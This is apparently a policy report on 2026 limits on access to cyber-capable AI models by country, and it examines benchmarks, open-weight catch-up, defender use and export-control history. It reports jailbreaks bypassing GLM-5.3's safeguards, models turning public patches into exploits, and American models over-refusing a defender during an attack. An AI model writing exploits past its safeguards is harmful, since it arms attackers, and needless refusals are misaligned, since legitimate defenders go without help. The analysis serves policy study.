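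| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | About 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, of 10 | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The 76 per cent figure comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives GLM-5.2's code-execution result.

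Kimi K3's most important result is that it never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. The benchmark also gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program, and Kimi K3 earned some. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which shows that it could take over a small, badly defended network by itself if somebody gave it a way in. But that success rate is a very rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from nearly zero to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps is better evidence that it was behind.

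UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 restricted which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found those models much less helpful for hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. For an attacker without vetted access, the gap in July was therefore smaller than the table shows.

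The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. If Moonshot relied on Fable 5, it could have collected plenty of excellent code but few excellent exploits, because Fable 5's classifiers sent risky cyber requests to an older model. Moonshot may also have put little effort into hacking. If distillation is the explanation, Anthropic's classifiers protected Fable 5's exploit-writing ability better than its ban on Chinese users, which had already failed.

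### GLM-5.3 and the rest of 2026

The gap in exploit writing soon narrowed. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5, by Z.ai's figures, which Baptista and Chen reported. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

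noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training. Post-training is everything a developer does after the model's initial training on huge amounts of text. It can include both copying other models and practice, so Z.ai's statement doesn't show how much of each it used. American agencies say that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry had already suggested that GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

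Whatever the mixture was, the jump took two months, so a developer with a good base model can evidently improve the model's hacking ability quickly once it decides to.

Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It had planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but a developer can't enforce that on someone else's computer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They rate its ability to build complete exploits as strong, like that of Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the counts as 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview.

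Other testers also found large gains. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

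A criminal could run GLM-5.3 on a few rented data-centre chips. Its 320 billion weights take up about 160 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Kimi K3 needs a large server because it has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at the same compression.

### How long the lead lasts

The usual way to estimate lead time is to take an open-weight model, find the first closed model with a similar score, and count the months between their releases.

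| Open-weight model | Measure | Comparable closed models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3, July | The Last Ones | Opus 4.6, February | About 5 |
| GLM-5.3, August | Building exploits | Mythos Preview, April | Just under 5 |
| GLM-5.3, August | Epoch AI's cyber index | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 |

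The GLM-5.2 results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have similar cyber ability. The index figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Kimi K3 row treats that model's 17 steps on The Last Ones as comparable to Opus 4.6's average of 16.

A reasonable central estimate is that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, and a safer range is three to ten. The upper end comes from 2025, when AISI measured gaps of six to ten months. The lower end allows for the gap to keep shrinking. In general ability, open models have been only about four months behind since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

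The right figure depends on which ability is measured. GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders on short tasks than on a long attack, as one would expect if long attacks need more practice. AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly closer to the leaders than they appear. People who download the weights can keep improving them.

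Sudden jumps in capability are harder to allow for. AISI warned that its summer estimate could not predict how quickly open models would match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 matched it at building exploits in about five months. GPT-6 Astra made another jump, and OpenAI rated it Critical in September. If the same gap applies, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. There is no public result for an open-weight model on Zero Energy, the hardest British cyber range. AISI has published results on it only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models later.

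These dates also show how long the general public waits, but a Chinese intelligence service could ask Z.ai for a model before its release, or for one that Z.ai never publishes. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, criminals in Romania would wait longer, but the Chinese state would not. The lead is therefore shortest against state intelligence services, the users a country limit can best justify excluding.

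### What a limit can slow down

An excluded country can catch up by copying restricted models, doing its own research, or using weights someone else has published. Refusing API access interferes only with copying. Chinese engineers can still build practice networks, and anyone can still download GLM-5.3.

A simple calculation shows why the importance of copying matters so much. Let *L* be the number of months a rival would need without copying, *c* the fraction of that time that copying saves, and *q* the fraction of copying that the limit prevents. If partial prevention removes a proportional part of the saving, the lead time is

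*T* = *L* × (1 − *c* × (1 − *q*))

Suppose the rival would need eight months to catch up alone, and copying saves a quarter of that. The lead is then six months with no limit on access, and seven with a limit that stops half of the copying. If the American agencies are right that copying is the core of the Chinese strategy, *c* is larger. A rival that would need twelve months alone, but saves half of them by copying, also catches up in six months, and the same limit would extend the lead to nine. The evidence so far fits both cases, because both produce the same six-month gap.

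*q* is probably low for a plain country rule. Anthropic already refused service to China when DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran the campaigns it reported, and they gained access through resellers. A new law would help only if it improved monitoring or put duties on the resellers.

Only vetted organisations were supposed to have access to Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 matched it at building exploits within five months. Z.ai could also have trained GLM-5.3 on the outputs of GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests. Restricting one model does little to stop copying when a similar one remains on sale. A rule to slow copying would have to cover every model of comparable ability, and it would work better if it kept exploit-writing out of public answers altogether, as a filter does.

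### Whether a few months are worth having

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with the best models to prepare before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues defend the restricted release of Mythos Preview on this ground, since its users found thousands of flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. If the best closed models keep improving, each new one will renew their lead.

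The case against limits is that most attackers don't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems. An open-weight model is good enough to exploit many of these, and it is cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

Fixes can even help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model turned them into an attack that could read files and steal passwords when someone merely loaded a web page. The attack worked against six recent releases. Defenders who use a restricted model to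 find and fix many flaws may therefore show attackers where those flaws are, unless the fixes reach users quickly.

Excluding attackers also pushes them towards models that nobody monitors. If the 2025 espionage group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, Anthropic could not have traced the group or warned its victims. This objection applies less to the most careful spies, who would avoid a monitored service anyway.

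There is little sign yet of a disaster from open weights. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is weak evidence, because attackers rarely announce which model they used and investigations take months. But if free access to a model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview turns out to do little damage, then *h*, the monthly harm from open access, was small for Mythos Preview too, and limiting it by country would have prevented little harm.

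Even a short lead is useful when a model can do something that no available substitute can. By that standard, a limit based on Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits should have ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026. A limit based on solving Zero Energy would have been easier to justify keeping in December. To know when to lift a limit, the government would have to test each major open-weight release promptly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary review framework so far does not cover open models.

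## Effects on defenders in allied countries

While a country limit lasts, it keeps the model from honest defenders in the excluded countries as well as from attackers. Premise 5 of the case for country limits is that delaying attackers is worth this loss. In 2026 the loss affected the limiting country's own people as well as foreigners, but it was smaller than many experts feared, because defenders were already finding flaws much faster than they could repair them.

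### How defenders use the models

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives an unusually full account of the work. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and its process has roughly five steps:

1. Staff pick a file or function and tell the model that it contains a bug.
2. The model writes small test cases and runs them, using a program called a harness that connects it to the browser. A suspicion counts only if a test makes the browser fail in a recognisable way, for example by using memory it has already released.
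3. Engineers throw out duplicates, rate how serious each bug is and pass it to someone who knows that part of the code.
4. That person writes a fix, and colleagues review and test it.
5. Mozilla ships the fix in an update, and users install it.

The second step made the method practical. Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to list the flaws in risky code, but so many of the answers were wrong that checking them wasn't worth the time.

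Mozilla usually stops investigating a bug once a test fails, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. Cloudflare, which handles roughly a fifth of web traffic, also wanted to know which of its flaws an attacker could use. The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains that earlier frontier models* reports that the company ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its code repositories. The model combined several small flaws into one working exploit and ran it to prove that it worked. Earlier models had found similar flaws but could not combine them. A hacking test measures the same skill, so an access limit triggered by that test would take away one of the abilities defenders most want from the model.

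Models can write fixes too, but someone has to check them carefully. Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) reports that when an AI assistant patched the company's own bugs, some of the patches fixed the bug but quietly broke something else.

### What they found

In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, meaning normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

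It is hard to say how much of this was due to the restricted model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Anthropic compares the two numbers, but Mozilla built its own harness after that first batch and credits the improvement to both better models and its own better methods. A team with only the older model could therefore have achieved some of the improvement.

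Other members of Project Glasswing also found many flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. A bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic was reporting on its own product. Mozilla's results are easier to check because it published a sample of the bug reports.

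### Why a repair abroad protects users at home

Frederik Braun manages Firefox's application security team from Berlin. Firefox is the same program in the United States and Germany, so his team's bug fixes protect users in both countries. The June 2026 order covered every destination outside the United States, so it would have barred him from using Mythos 5 in Berlin, regardless of his citizenship.

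Much of the software that Americans rely on comes from allied countries. Daniel Stenberg works from Sweden as the lead developer of curl, a free tool for transferring data that is built into phones, cars and servers worldwide. Siemens, a German company, makes controllers for American factories. If either misses a flaw, attackers can use it against American targets.

In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised two presidents, similarly argues that the United States harms its own security if a lack of good defensive tools weakens its allies' critical infrastructure. The monthly loss to excluded defenders, *d* in the earlier calculation, should also include the loss to people at home who use those defenders' products.

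Some repairs protect only the organization that makes them and the people it serves, as when a hospital in Hamburg corrects an insecure setting on its own network.

### How few flaws had a fix

About five months after Glasswing began, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public records and counted 26,153 findings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 of them (0.8 per cent) as fixed, while its summary page at the time gave 421 (1.6 per cent). Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

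Both percentages make repair look worse than it was, because most of the 26,153 findings were only candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw the model produced, before anyone has checked it. The records also cover only Anthropic's own scans of open-source software and omit flaws that Glasswing partners fixed in their own products.

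The counts that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November show where the findings pile up:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported total includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review. About one in eight reported findings had a patch, which users still had to install.

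The delays come from a shortage of people. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and open-source maintainers are often volunteers. In the spring, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

Inaccurate severity ratings waste some of that time. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity also mentions Stenberg's experience with curl, where five reported flaws turned out to be one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

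### Who went without the models

European banks were among the first to complain. In April, hours after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in financial executives to warn them about it. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other American banks began testing the model at the officials' urging, while European banks had to wait for access. Anthropic was choosing each organisation itself, not applying a country rule. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, nevertheless praised the company for limiting access.

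The June order then took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing's foreign members, though some organisations in the programme kept the older Mythos Preview. By NATO's July summit in Ankara, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the American government as deciding which allies got the models most capable of hacking. The European Union's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 only after Brussels negotiated for it, and was testing it by 10 September, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

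American agencies lost access too. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts were told they would lose the model. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had permission to use Mythos only through Glasswing. The Economist's defence editor, citing an American official, said they no longer had access. The same official said Senator Warner had misunderstood the briefing behind his remark about Mythos breaking into classified systems. According to the official, the work was a red-team exercise.

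That month, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could change cyberattacks within months. At the time, the order was keeping Mythos 5 from every member except the United States, and parts of the NSA had also lost access.

Nationality limits are especially awkward for companies with staff in several countries. Legion LegalTech, the American firm that sued over the order, had software developers in Canada who lost access to the models, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the software company APIContext, told the magazine that development teams, suppliers and customers are "inherently international". A bank with a security team split between London and New York would have to divide the team's work by nationality or stop using the models.

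After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests. This is the clearest case of a defender being refused help during an attack. Filters caused the refusals, regardless of nationality, so a country limit that exempted every ally would not have prevented them. Five senators described the incident in an August letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) and asked officials how they would avoid cutting off allied users, infrastructure operators and foreign employees who pose no security risk.

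### What anyone has measured

The organisations that lost access are known, as is roughly how long some of them waited. Nobody has published a count of flaws that stayed unfixed because of the order, or identified an attack that succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos 5.

The harm from 18 days without the model was probably small. Foreign members had used Mythos 5 for only three days when the order arrived. A partner that already had a list of several hundred unrepaired flaws could keep repairing those. An organisation that had just joined and had no such list lost more, though it could still use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

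Most of the alarming statements were predictions. In an opinion article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Elly Rostoum writes that the ban hurt defenders. Her evidence is that the order punished a routine task, since security teams find, fix and test bugs every day. This is a good reason to expect harm, especially from a longer ban, but it does not measure how much occurred.

### The open letter of June 2026

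On 14 June, two days after the order, Alex Stamos published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift it. Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, now works for the security firm Corridor. Counts of the signatories differ because people kept signing. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54, and SC Media later reported 126. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June.

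The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories argued that a model must be able to recognise insecure code to write secure code, so this ability should not count as offensive. They also said that GPT-5.5 and a Chinese open-weight model could reproduce the research behind the order. If the government did regulate models, they wanted it to rely on scientific tests, make rules democratically, give companies time to fix problems and restrict no more than public safety required.

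Some critics thought the letter contradicted itself, since defenders can't lose much when the government removes one model if others are about as good. Zack Korman, who co-founded the security company Embroidery, also pointed out that Glasswing kept Mythos from most defenders anyway. The signatories could answer the charge of contradiction by saying that the jailbreak may have given attackers nothing new, even though the whole model does more than its rivals when a defender uses it openly. But that answer works only if Mythos 5 is clearly better at defensive work, and the letter contains no evidence that it is.

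The government did not publicly answer the technical argument. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment on 15 June. That day, an official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its unwillingness to address the government's concerns had damaged trust. Even if accurate, these criticisms explain officials' anger at Anthropic but do not justify cutting off a German hospital's access to the model.

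Stamos told Axios that the administration had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. That precedent has not held so far. The order ended two weeks later, and by October individual researchers could apply for a Mythos model with fewer safeguards.

### When repair is the limit

Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 flaws, and its team fixes a fraction *r* of the remaining ones each month. After *n* months the number left is

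1,000 × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A team that starts with 1,000 flaws and fixes 10 per cent of the remainder each month has 531 left after six months, compared with 886 for a team that fixes 2 per cent. If a restricted model would move a team from the slower rate to the faster one, six months without access would leave it with 355 extra flaws.

The model only has this effect if the team can repair flaws fast enough. A team must find a flaw before fixing it, so *r* is the smaller of the share of flaws it can find each month and the share it can repair. If the team can find 10 per cent a month with the restricted model and 4 per cent with a public one, but can repair only 2 per cent, it will have 886 flaws left with either model.

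Open-source maintainers are close to that position. Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 between Garrity's review and 2 November, or about 100 a month. That monthly rate was about 5 per cent of the reported flaws still waiting for a patch at the time of Garrity's review, and about 2 per cent of the larger backlog in November. Anthropic probably misses some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them.

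Mozilla's engineers fixed more than ten times as many bugs in April 2026 as in a normal month of the previous year, so they must have been limited by how fast they could find bugs, rather than how fast they could fix them. Withholding the model from Mozilla would have left hundreds of bugs of known kinds in a browser that people use in every country.

A team that can't fix flaws any faster may still benefit from a better model if the model helps it choose which to fix first. Suppose attackers could exploit 100 of 1,000 flaws. If the team fixes 2 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, it makes 114 repairs in six months. If it picks flaws at random, it fixes about 11 of the dangerous ones and leaves 89. If the model correctly identifies all the dangerous flaws, the team can fix all 100. If only half of the flaws that the model ranks first are dangerous, the 114 repairs cover 57 dangerous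 flaws and leave 43. Claude's inflated severity ratings show that this ranking can go wrong, but a working exploit like the one Cloudflare got from Mythos Preview is much better evidence that a flaw is dangerous than a rating is.

Models may also speed up repair. Anthropic says companies used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they were fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. But Opus 4.7 was generally available, so a defender excluded from Mythos could have done the same.

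Exclusion will harm defenders more as repair gets easier. If the team in the example learns to repair 10 per cent of its flaws a month but can find only 4 per cent with a public model, it has 783 left after six months, instead of the 531 it would have if it could find flaws as fast as it could repair them. Several efforts are under way to make repair easier. Seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, funded $12.5 million in grants to help open-source maintainers deal with the flood of reports, according to the Atlantic Council. House members asked Cairncross in a May letter (Office of Representative Latta, 2026) for a plan to coordinate disclosures and give more trusted defenders controlled access. In July the administration set up a group in which AI developers and essential services share the flaws they find and avoid duplicating work (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch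 AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

The repair argument is right about many defenders in 2026, but it is a poor basis for a lasting limit. It also doesn't justify denying access to foreign teams in particular, since American maintainers are short of time too.

### The case for leaving allies out

A government might still exclude allied defenders because any user can leak access. Matthew Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the Defense Department, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that unauthorised access to restricted models was one of two developments that reportedly made the White House change its approach. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China could use such access to copy the model through distillation.

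The size of this risk depends on how many people already have access. Assume, as in the earlier example, that each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of letting an outsider in:

| People with access | Chance of a leak within three months |
|---|---|
| 500 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 5,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

Excluding foreign users cuts the risk of a leak nearly in half if they are 500 of 1,000 users, but if they are 5,000 of 10,000, a leak remains likely without them. The risk of a leak is therefore a reason to keep the group of users very small, but not to choose them by nationality. Stenberg's laptop in Sweden is no more likely to be the source of a leak than an engineer's in Seattle, unless his government or his security is worse.

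A better argument for excluding most allied defenders, at least at first, is that their software suppliers can protect them. The Hamburg hospital could benefit from the 271 repairs in Firefox by installing an update, without using Mythos Preview itself. A few large suppliers of browsers, operating systems and network equipment can protect hundreds of millions of people this way. If these suppliers get the model some weeks before everyone else, they can repair the most widely used software while few outsiders have the tool.

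Some of those suppliers are foreign, though, so a sensible head start would include them. The benefit of a head start also shrinks with time. Once the big suppliers have dealt with their most serious flaws, the hospital still has its own network and badly configured machines, which no supplier will examine. Ferren goes further and argues for getting the tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious actors get them too. This argument is easier to accept for a filtered model than for one that will write a complete exploit for anybody.

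Premise 5 looks weak for close allies after the first few weeks. Giving access to vetted organisations in those countries adds little danger, and some of them repair software that Americans use. The premise is stronger for China and Russia, although hospitals there also have software flaws to fix.

### The intrusion-software rules of 2013 to 2021

Governments have tried before to control hacking tools without hindering the people who defend against them. Swire compares the June order to American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s. A later attempt to control "intrusion software" is a closer match because it covered the tools and knowledge of security research.

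The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on common lists of exports to control. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added systems and software for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software. They defined intrusion software roughly as software that evades a computer's monitoring or protections to take data or run outside commands. They also added the know-how for developing it.

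In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its version of export controls on hacking tools, which would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Companies exporting to close allies would still have had to apply, though their applications would have received favourable treatment. Exports of tools that included or supported zero-day exploits would have faced a presumption of refusal.

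Security researchers objected that the wording covered their ordinary work. Researchers often have to show how to exploit a flaw to explain why it is dangerous. An American who sent such an explanation to a software maker in Munich might have been exporting controlled technology, as might a company whose engineers in California and Zurich discussed the bug. Google said it could need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences, and that nobody should need one to report a bug and get it fixed.

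The department withdrew and reconsidered the proposal, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members. Katie Moussouris, who would review the Amazon report for Anthropic in 2026, joined the American delegation as a technical expert. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it or coordinating the repair, and for cyber incident response, which means sharing the information needed to deal with an attack.

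The American rule came in October 2021 and took effect the next March. It put the tools on the control list but added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which works partly by country:

- **Most countries, including nearly all close allies:** exports need no licence.
- **Government users in a longer list of countries, including China and Russia:** exports generally need a licence.
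- **Private users in China, Russia and some other countries:** exports generally need a licence, but banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies are exempt, as are vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
- **Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria:** the exception did not apply.

An exporter can't use the exception for any customer if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will attack systems without their owners' permission.

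A rule on AI models could borrow much of the 2021 exception. It could let vetted organisations in allied countries use a restricted model without individual licences, and judge customers in listed countries partly by what those customers do. Unlike the June 2026 order, the 2021 exception also does not restrict most foreign private-sector employees inside the United States.

The exemptions for disclosure and incident response cover only the sharing of information about a flaw or an attack, so they would need rewriting to let defenders who are locked out of a model use it. During an attack, these defenders would need permission within hours, so a provider would have to vet allied hospitals and emergency response teams beforehand. It would also have to switch off some filters for them.

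The United States took eight years to turn the international agreement on intrusion software into a regulation. Open-weight models catch up with a restricted model in about four to seven months. If a government starts negotiating exemptions for its allies only after a model crosses the threshold, open-weight models will probably catch up before it finishes, and the limit will no longer serve any purpose.

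## Effects on countries' decisions to build their own models

A country that loses access to a foreign model may decide to build its own. Premise 6 of the case for country limits is that such decisions won't create enough new danger to cancel the limits' benefit. In 2026, Anthropic's refusals and the June order led to many speeches and brought some business to a French competitor, but governments had announced their largest national programmes before the order.

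### Why control of a network gives others a reason to leave

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published the best-known theory of this kind of power in 2019. Many global networks depend on a few hubs, because new users join where the existing ones are. Banks, for instance, send most of their international payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging company in Belgium. A government with legal power over a hub can cut others off and watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect. Under strong American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

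Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI and describe the June order as closing a chokepoint. The panopticon effect is also possible. A German bank that asks an American model to look for flaws in its payment system describes that system to an American company, and an American court could order the company to hand over the description.

The same theory implies that using this power weakens it. As Woodward and Rogoyski put it, coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it.

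A hospital can switch to another AI model without waiting for anybody else, whereas a bank that leaves SWIFT by itself can no longer message the banks that stay. Users can therefore leave an AI model quickly if a good substitute exists. If there isn't one, somebody has to build it, which may take years.

### Galileo: a slow and expensive exit

The United States military runs GPS, the satellite navigation system, and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, which improved typical accuracy from about 100 metres to about 20. But the United States could still deny the signal in a crisis.

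European governments approved the development of their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in March 2002, almost two years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. They were responding to the risk that it would do so again. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would lack the ability to degrade the signal. Europe kept building Galileo, which began offering services in December 2016, after roughly €10 billion of public spending.

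Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls a capability the whole world depends on, even friendly states will build their own. This is a little too simple, because European officials also wanted an aerospace industry and its jobs. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, might have gone ahead, perhaps more slowly, even if nobody had feared that the United States would cut off access to GPS.

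The duplication had some benefit, because most new phones use both GPS and Galileo and get a more accurate position than either would give alone. The United States also kept some influence by negotiating. In 2004 it persuaded the Europeans to change the design of a Galileo signal so that American forces could jam it in a war zone without jamming their own GPS signal.

### Encryption: a quick and cheap exit

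In the 1990s, US export controls treated strong encryption as a weapon. American companies could sell it freely at home, but for much of the decade they could easily export only software with short, 40-bit keys. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used the university's idle computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

When American rules restricted encryption exports, foreign companies supplied their own products. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Thawte, a South African start-up, began by building a secure web server that the American rules didn't restrict.

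Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that published mathematics could not be contained, and that the Clinton administration gave way in 1996 by moving most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter controls. The government had dropped most of the remaining limits by 2000.

Some of the 805 products would have existed without the controls, because online shopping created demand for encryption everywhere. The controls also did not permanently end the United States' lead in software. The American company VeriSign bought Thawte for about $575 million soon after the survey.

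Limiting access by country should cause a quick move to open-weight models and a much slower increase in the number of new developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, as anyone could copy a published encryption method. An encryption method can fit on a few pages, and a competent programmer can turn it into a product within months. Training a new frontier model is closer to building a satellite navigation system, which needs dozens of satellites.

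### Mistral and the European banks

The first European response came before any government order. In April 2026, Anthropic left European banks out of the first group to receive Mythos Preview. By mid-May, the French company Mistral AI was discussing its own cybersecurity model with the banks, according to *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that BNP Paribas, the eurozone's largest bank by assets, was one of several institutions helping to develop the model.

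BNP also extended its partnership with Mistral by three years. The partnership dates from 2023, and the companies announced nothing concrete about cybersecurity, as heise's *European answer to Mythos* points out. Still, the episode shows that when a private company chooses its customers, those it leaves out can turn to a competitor. Even if a government exempts allies from its country limit, they may look for alternatives if the provider doesn't give them access.

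After the June order, Mistral had a better sales pitch. In August it announced new European infrastructure for running models. *Mistral eröffnet Hub in München* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) reports that when Mistral opened an office in Munich in September, it offered banks AI without an overseas "kill switch" but had no new financial product to announce.

Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reports that Mistral opened a public preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October. The company promotes the model's cyber-defence abilities and the option for organisations to run it on their own servers. Mistral had released Large 3 in December 2025, so a successor was due even without the June order. The order may have affected what Mistral emphasised more than whether it built the model.

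### What political leaders said and asked for

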